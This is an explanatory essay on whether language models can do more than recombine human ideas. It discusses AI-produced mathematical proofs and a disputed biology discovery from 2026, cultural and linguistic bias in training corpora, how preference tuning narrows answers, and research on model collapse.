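In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 12 language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament and took the median of their answers. That median was about as accurate as the median of 925 human forecasters. The models leaned toward "yes", although the outcomes split almost evenly. Pooling can't remove a bias that most models share. In a second experiment, the researchers showed two of the models the human median, which improved their forecasts, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better. All these models are now long out of date, and 31 questions may have been too few to detect a real difference between models and people.

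People also make shared errors when they forecast. In 2026, superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems by the end of the year. The Millennium problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that prediction markets also gave low odds that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The proof came in November 2026. One surprise doesn't prove that a 10% forecast was wrong, but a model that averaged what people expected would also have given the proof low odds.

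### The unit distance problem

If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Nine points in a three-by-three grid with a spacing of 1 give 12 such pairs. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that with a carefully chosen spacing, the number of pairs in a grid grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that for large enough n, every arrangement has fewer than n^1.01 such pairs, and that the same is true for any other fixed power above 1. The best upper limit anyone had proved was about n^(4/3).

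On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about the theory of computing. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, but OpenAI is the paper's only listed author.

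Mathematicians were impressed by the result but did not think the model had invented new mathematics. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, called it a milestone, and that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools were already known, but applying them to this problem appears to have been new. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the ideas came from a distant branch of mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

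Jacob Tsimerman, another Toronto mathematician, suggested a different advantage, that models can work on difficult approaches for longer than people can without being overwhelmed. If he is right, a model could solve a problem using only ideas that mathematicians already had, by following a discouraging line of reasoning much further than they did.

Several of the experts OpenAI consulted pointed out that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically much richer than a disproof. To disprove it, the model had to find one family of arrangements, whereas a proof would have had to rule out every arrangement, which usually takes new insight. Mathematicians substantially improved the model's result within weeks. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes a further counterexample that people constructed largely by themselves, inspired directly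 by the model's work.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point to another point using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, but it could still send two distant points to the same place. Mathematicians had proved that this can't happen when the polynomials have degree 1 or 2, and many wrong proofs of the general conjecture had appeared.

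In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional map that is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Monash Lens. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle. It reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in any higher dimension, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

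The map fits in a few lines, and anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Quantum Calculus published a short program that does the algebra. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map is quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. A three-dimensional map of even moderate degree can have hundreds of coefficients, and almost all choices of those coefficients fail.

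The model gave its answer without an explanation, so mathematicians had to supply one afterwards. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that some simple properties account for which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients. This makes it hard to judge how far the model recombined known ideas, because a short formula doesn't show whether it came from a general insight, trial and error, or an approach somebody had once abandoned.

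### The Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, a player gives each item in a network a colour from a fixed set. Each link joins two items and has a rule that allows only one colour for the second item once the first is coloured, and vice versa. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because the player can try each colour on one item and follow the links to work out the rest. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes hard if a few rules must fail. With enough colours, it would be NP-hard even to distinguish a network in which 99% of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of problems that most experts believe have no fast solution.

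Suppose you want to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more would be NP-hard. The conjecture has similar consequences for many other problems. Before 2026, the closest anyone had come to proving it was a 2018 result by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra, which showed that unique games are hard when about half of the rules can hold.

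OpenAI released a full proof by one of its models on October 6, 2026, along with a version that a computer can check. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is a much stronger claim than mathematicians made about the unit distance result. It is one specialist's early judgement, and a new construction can have familiar parts, but Moshkovitz knew the earlier attempts very well and was in a good position to recognize a variation on one of them.

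### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as input, each with a real part and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the real part is exactly 1/2 wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood zeros at negative even numbers. The positions of the zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers occur. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and a standard formula overestimates this by only about 38,000. If Riemann was right, the formula's error in counting the primes below a number never grows much faster than the square root of that number.

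Computers had checked trillions of zeros of the Riemann zeta function and found no exception to the Riemann hypothesis, but for a long time nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. By October 2026, an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules this out, was public. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the proof and could explain it.

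The full proof came on November 20 from Alpöge, who had worked with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts 175,187 separate modules. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and that several independently written checkers accept it. As *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) explains, they also confirmed that it proves the right statement, since a checker would equally accept a valid proof of an easier claim. The statement came from Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that people had built over many years, and Mathlib is the proof's only direct dependency.

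Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet know why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Lean community looks forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas, but Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether those ideas will be useful elsewhere.

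Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's release. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced the draft a few hours after the release, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, people did not need AI to prove the hypothesis. Mathematicians could then compare the two proofs, which might be the quickest way to find out whether the machine's proof contains ideas that no person had.

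### A disputed discovery in biology

It is fairly easy to tell whether a solution to a famous mathematical problem is new, because an earlier public solution would have attracted attention at once. It is much harder to tell whether a discovery is new in biology, where researchers may study something for years before they publish. This became a problem when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on September 23 that Claude had made a discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

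Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. The agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. In one system, from viruses that infect bacteria, a known enzyme sits next to a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method. Human scientists then found that an infecting virus copies the repeats into separate RNA molecules, so the repeats evidently do something, but nobody knows what.

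Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team had not published this work but had shared unpublished material with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mestre worried that later versions of Claude had learned from these conversations. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse the company of taking it deliberately. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much scientists guided the search.

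The technical report partly supports him on this last point. It says that the search ran without human intervention but that later "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. Four of its six authors are senior molecular biologists, according to Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas, who told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarizes an objection from other biologists that spotting an odd group of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is finding out what those genes do.

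Who found the repeats first is a separate question from how Claude found them. Two groups searching public DNA databases could easily notice the same thing, and Mestre's team could deserve the credit even if Claude learned nothing from its work. The best evidence about how Claude found the repeats comes from Anthropic itself. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the raw DNA and remarking on the repeats. They also traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This suggests that Claude noticed the repeats rather than remembered them, although a model that had read about them might also have been quicker to remark on them. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing both Claude's training data and Mestre's unpublished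 work.

The dispute also shows a limit to the idea that a model can only pass on what people have written. DNA is not human writing, and nobody had examined most of the sequences in the database. If Claude found the repeats by reading the sequences, it learned something about viruses directly from their DNA, though people had collected and sequenced the samples.

### What is left of the idea that models recombine

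The mathematical results rule out the view that a model can only repeat or average what it has read. For at least the unit distance problem, the corpus contained no answer to retrieve, and averaging its sources would probably have led the model to wrongly accept Erdős's conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. The results don't show that imitation alone would have been enough, because these models had almost certainly also been trained on problems whose answers a program could check.

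A weaker view is that models only recombine human ideas. The unit distance result is compatible with this view, since the model applied known tools to a problem where people had not used them. But Henrich argues that most human inventions also recombine existing things. If so, recombination doesn't distinguish models from people, and the view is interesting only if it includes the claim that people can do more than recombine.

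One candidate is inventing new tools. Moshkovitz's description of the Unique Games proof counts against the claim that models can't do this, but the Riemann hypothesis may provide a better test. In March 2026, Tao told Patel that he expected a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before. Such a connection would be a very impressive form of recombination, but a new type of mathematics would be hard to describe that way. Nobody can say which of these the 17 million lines contain until people understand them.

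Another candidate is deciding which questions are worth asking. Riemann, Keller, Erdős and Khot posed the four problems that the models answered, and generations of mathematicians defined the terms and worked out why the answers would matter. Claude's agents chose for themselves which DNA looked interesting, but people had told them to search the database, so this was a modest form of asking questions. A stronger test would be whether mathematicians and biologists start spending years on questions that first came from a model.

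## Whose intelligence a model reflects, and what it loses

Mathematicians publish most of their results, often in English, so a language model can learn a large part of what they know. Much less of what a Malawian farmer or a boatbuilder knows reaches the web. A model can combine only what its training data contains, and tuning then makes some of that material more likely to shape its answers than the rest.

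### Who wrote the corpus

Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's collection of over 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), it omits pages that require a login, including much of social media. About 43% of its pages are in English. Estimates of English's share of the whole web differ widely, partly because they count different things. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, puts it at about 20% of web pages, slightly ahead of Chinese.

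Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates this mix by having base models each generate 100,000 passages without a prompt, then identifying the language of each passage.

| | English | Russian | German | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 9.8% | 6.4% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
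| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 22.8% |

Llama 2's developers did publish its language mix, and the method ranked the languages in roughly the right order (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). The exact percentages are less certain, and the software may count some computer code as English. Even so, these models seem to have learned from far more English than a random sample of Common Crawl would contain.

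The imbalance affects some abilities more than others. Takase and Honda found that models' scores on mathematics and general exams in Japanese rose with the total computation used to train them, while their knowledge of Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. Sarashina2.2, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus that was about 21% Japanese, answered 52.0% of the questions in one test of such knowledge. A Qwen2.5 model ten times larger answered 26.8%, although it did better at mathematics in Japanese (76.0% against 60.4%). The models differed in many other ways, so the pattern is only approximate. But it makes sense that a skill like long division carries over from one language to another, while knowledge of a local festival comes mainly from people who write about it.

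Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In 2026, 29.7% of the pages in Common Crawl had addresses with European endings such as .de, 8.9% had Asian ones and 0.6% had African ones. Another 45% ended in .com or .net, which sites in any country can use, so the regional figures miss most American sites.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to sort 30.9 billion web documents by region using their web addresses, and could place about a quarter of them. They found text on every cultural topic for every large region, but some regions had over 100 times as much as others. For Middle Africa, they counted 20.5 million documents in English and only 1.6 million in the region's other main languages. Some of the English pages may have nothing to do with the region, because a registrar used to give away addresses ending in .ga (Gabon) and .cf (the Central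 African Republic). They warn that a page's regional label is weak evidence of who wrote it. They could link just 546 documents in Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, to that country. A model may therefore learn about some societies mainly from what outsiders, or those societies' English-speaking minorities, have written.

### Which people the answers resemble

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to the World Values Survey with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The survey covers religion, family, trust, politics and similar subjects. The researchers asked GPT each question 1,000 times. For each country, they calculated how closely GPT's answers followed the average human answers across 262 survey variables. They then compared these similarity scores with an existing measure of each country's cultural distance from the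 United States, available for 49 countries.

GPT generally resembled people less the more their culture differed from America's (a correlation of −0.70). It was closest to people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Psychologists call Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies "WEIRD", partly because their members often give unusual answers by world standards.

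GPT also resembled people in WEIRD societies on a test of thinking style. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in these societies tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", GPT mostly suggested personal characteristics rather than family ties or social roles, as people in WEIRD societies do.

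Atari and colleagues think the training data are the most likely cause, but their test can't separate the effect of the data from that of later tuning. The people who judge chatbots are also unrepresentative. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection associated with Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. English made up 76.3% of the conversations, while English speakers make up about 26% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

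Later tests have also found that models lean Western, but not always towards the same countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which five GPT models resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models told to answer as a "typical person" resembled Catholic European countries. Their answers also varied much less than people's, and telling a model which country to represent only partly corrected the bias. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, The Economist gave the survey to 25 frontier models. Most favoured self-expression over survival and collective needs, but the models differed surprisingly widely from one another.

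These tests may not be precise enough to match a model to a particular culture. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) cites a 2025 study of five frontier models, which found that the models' apparent values were unstable, that their agreement with a culture on some questions didn't predict agreement on others, and that prompts didn't reliably make them represent a given culture. The general Western leaning is better established than any model's exact position, since it appears across different models and in tasks that don't ask about values.

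### What nobody wrote down

Even a corpus that represented every language in proportion to its speakers would leave out much of what people know. A baker can feel when dough has rested long enough. A recipe writer may describe that dough as "springy", but the word helps most if the reader has already handled dough. A model can learn to repeat the advice, and perhaps to explain the chemistry, without being able to judge whether the dough is ready.

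Much reasoning also stays private. A published proof usually omits the failed approaches its author spent weeks on, and meeting minutes may record a decision but not the doubts a junior employee kept quiet about. A corpus therefore shows what people concluded more often than how they got there. Reinforcement learning can fill part of this gap when a program can check the answer, but this is harder when success depends on touch or on knowing which colleague to believe.

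### How tuning narrows the range

A base model gives answers probabilities that roughly match how often they appear in its corpus, so pretraining alone preserves less common answers. Tuning on human ratings can remove these answers even if many raters like them.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to compare time to a river or to a thief, and 60 of 100 raters prefer the river. Developers usually add a penalty that discourages the model from moving too far from the base model. If β is the strength of this penalty, the standard method aims for:

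new odds of "river" = old odds × (60/40)^(1/β)

| Strength of the penalty, β | River | Thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

Developers often use values much closer to 0.1 than to 1. The model then almost always produces what the raters only mildly preferred. Each answer is slightly more likely to please, but a thousand users who ask for a metaphor will nearly all get the same one. A low sampling temperature narrows the range of answers further.

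Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, selected 100, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 is an exact match. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even at a temperature of 1.

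Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced exactly the same one. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that developers may share data sources or train on text from other models.

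These similarity figures sound more extreme than they are. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, because both answers were about the same thing. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic doesn't explain all of their similarity.

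Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that nobody measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers to a request for a metaphor about time mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models may be copying a human habit rather than narrowing the range of answers people would give.

The less common answers haven't disappeared from the models either. When the prompt told them to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers researchers could classify. A better prompt can therefore spread a model's answers more evenly, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly in this experiment.

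### Why a group needs different answers

Variety can help a group even when it doesn't help any one member. It lets individual errors cancel out and lets people search in different directions. Suppose ten engineers are trying to stop a leak, each with a different idea that has an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If they all instead follow the same chatbot suggestion, which has a 15% chance of working, each engineer has a better idea, but the group's chance of stopping the leak falls to 15%.

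In *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*, Jason Burton and colleagues (2024) warn that models could reduce the diversity that groups depend on, create a false impression of consensus, and discourage people from contributing to shared resources such as Wikipedia. They also say models can benefit groups by translating between participants, helping them develop ideas and summarizing large discussions. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models with different perspectives could debate one another and find connections that no person has noticed. Whether a model helps or harms a group therefore depends partly on whether it adds to the members' ideas or replaces them.

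*The Social Edge of Intelligence*, by Bright Simons in The Ideas Letter, describes an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser that shows the trade-off. About 300 writers wrote short stories, some with help from GPT-4. Judges rated the stories written with help as more creative on average, but those stories were more like one another. Unlike the study of metaphors, this experiment includes a human comparison, but it covers only one kind of writing and one old model.

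### Whether AI weakens its own source

Simons, a Ghanaian entrepreneur and policy analyst, builds a much larger argument on results like this in the essay, which appeared in April 2026. He imagines training models of the same design on everything people wrote in Egypt and Mesopotamia around 3000 BC, then on the writing of Athens in 300 BC, Baghdad in AD 1000 and the modern world. Each model, he argues, would be more capable than the last. He concludes that a model's intelligence comes from the social complexity of the civilization behind its text, and he calls every token "a fossil of social interaction". In his account, new institutions such as universities and scientific societies led people to argue and cooperate in more demanding ways, and their writing preserves the results.

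Simons calls the second half of the argument the Social Edge Paradox. People who rely on AI may think less for themselves, write more alike and talk to one another less. Companies that replace junior staff with AI also remove the jobs in which people learn unwritten skills from experienced colleagues. If models depend on rich human exchange, the success of current models would then gradually weaken later ones.

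The thought experiment illustrates that a corpus contains ways of reasoning that people had to invent. Even proof checkers, which let models go beyond what anyone has written, depend on centuries of work in logic. But the civilizations also differ in how much they wrote and knew, so the comparison can't show that social complexity is what matters. Models trained on the same text differ in capability when their design, size or computation changes, so Simons is wrong to say at one point that intelligence doesn't depend on these. Simons later accepts that all three matter but expects them to stop producing progress if human exchange declines.

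Some of the evidence for that decline is suggestive. Simons cites a survey of 319 office workers who reported using no critical thinking in 40% of the tasks they did with AI. Simons also cites Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI and put the gap at 19% in August 2026. But people may reasonably think less about routine tasks, and employment figures don't show whether the next generation of experts will know less.

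For the effect on models, Simons relies mainly on a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a series of language models, each on text that the previous one had written, and the output steadily worsened. Rare content disappeared first, because a model's output can omit it by chance. Suppose an unusual idea occurs in one passage out of 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 passages to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces the idea at exactly the right rate, there is a 37% chance that none of the passages will contain it, in which case the successor can't learn it from them.

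However, this collapse happens when machine-written text replaces the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied the case where developers keep the human data and add machine-written text to it. In a simple mathematical model, replacing the data each time makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is 100 times as large after 100 generations. If the data accumulate, each generation adds less error than the one before (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the original error. In their experiments with language models, keeping the original data also prevented the collapse.

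Accumulation is closer to what developers do. Almost half of the K2-Horizon corpus is machine-written, and synthetic bootstrapped pretraining improved models by adding such text to real documents. Developers can also filter the text they generate and, in mathematics and programming, check whether it is correct. So the growing use of synthetic text isn't by itself evidence that models will get worse.

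But these successes don't refute Simons either. Keeping old human writing preserves what people had already worked out, but it doesn't supply what they would have worked out next. The studies of synthetic text also don't test what happens if new human writing becomes more uniform because writers all use similar models.

The untested part of Simons's claim is therefore that less human exchange would make later models less capable. Researchers could investigate this by training identical models on equal amounts of human writing from communities that rely on AI to different degrees, then comparing how well the models solve unfamiliar problems. They would also need to choose communities with similar expertise that write about similar subjects, or the comparison would have the same problem as the one between ancient Egypt and modern Europe.
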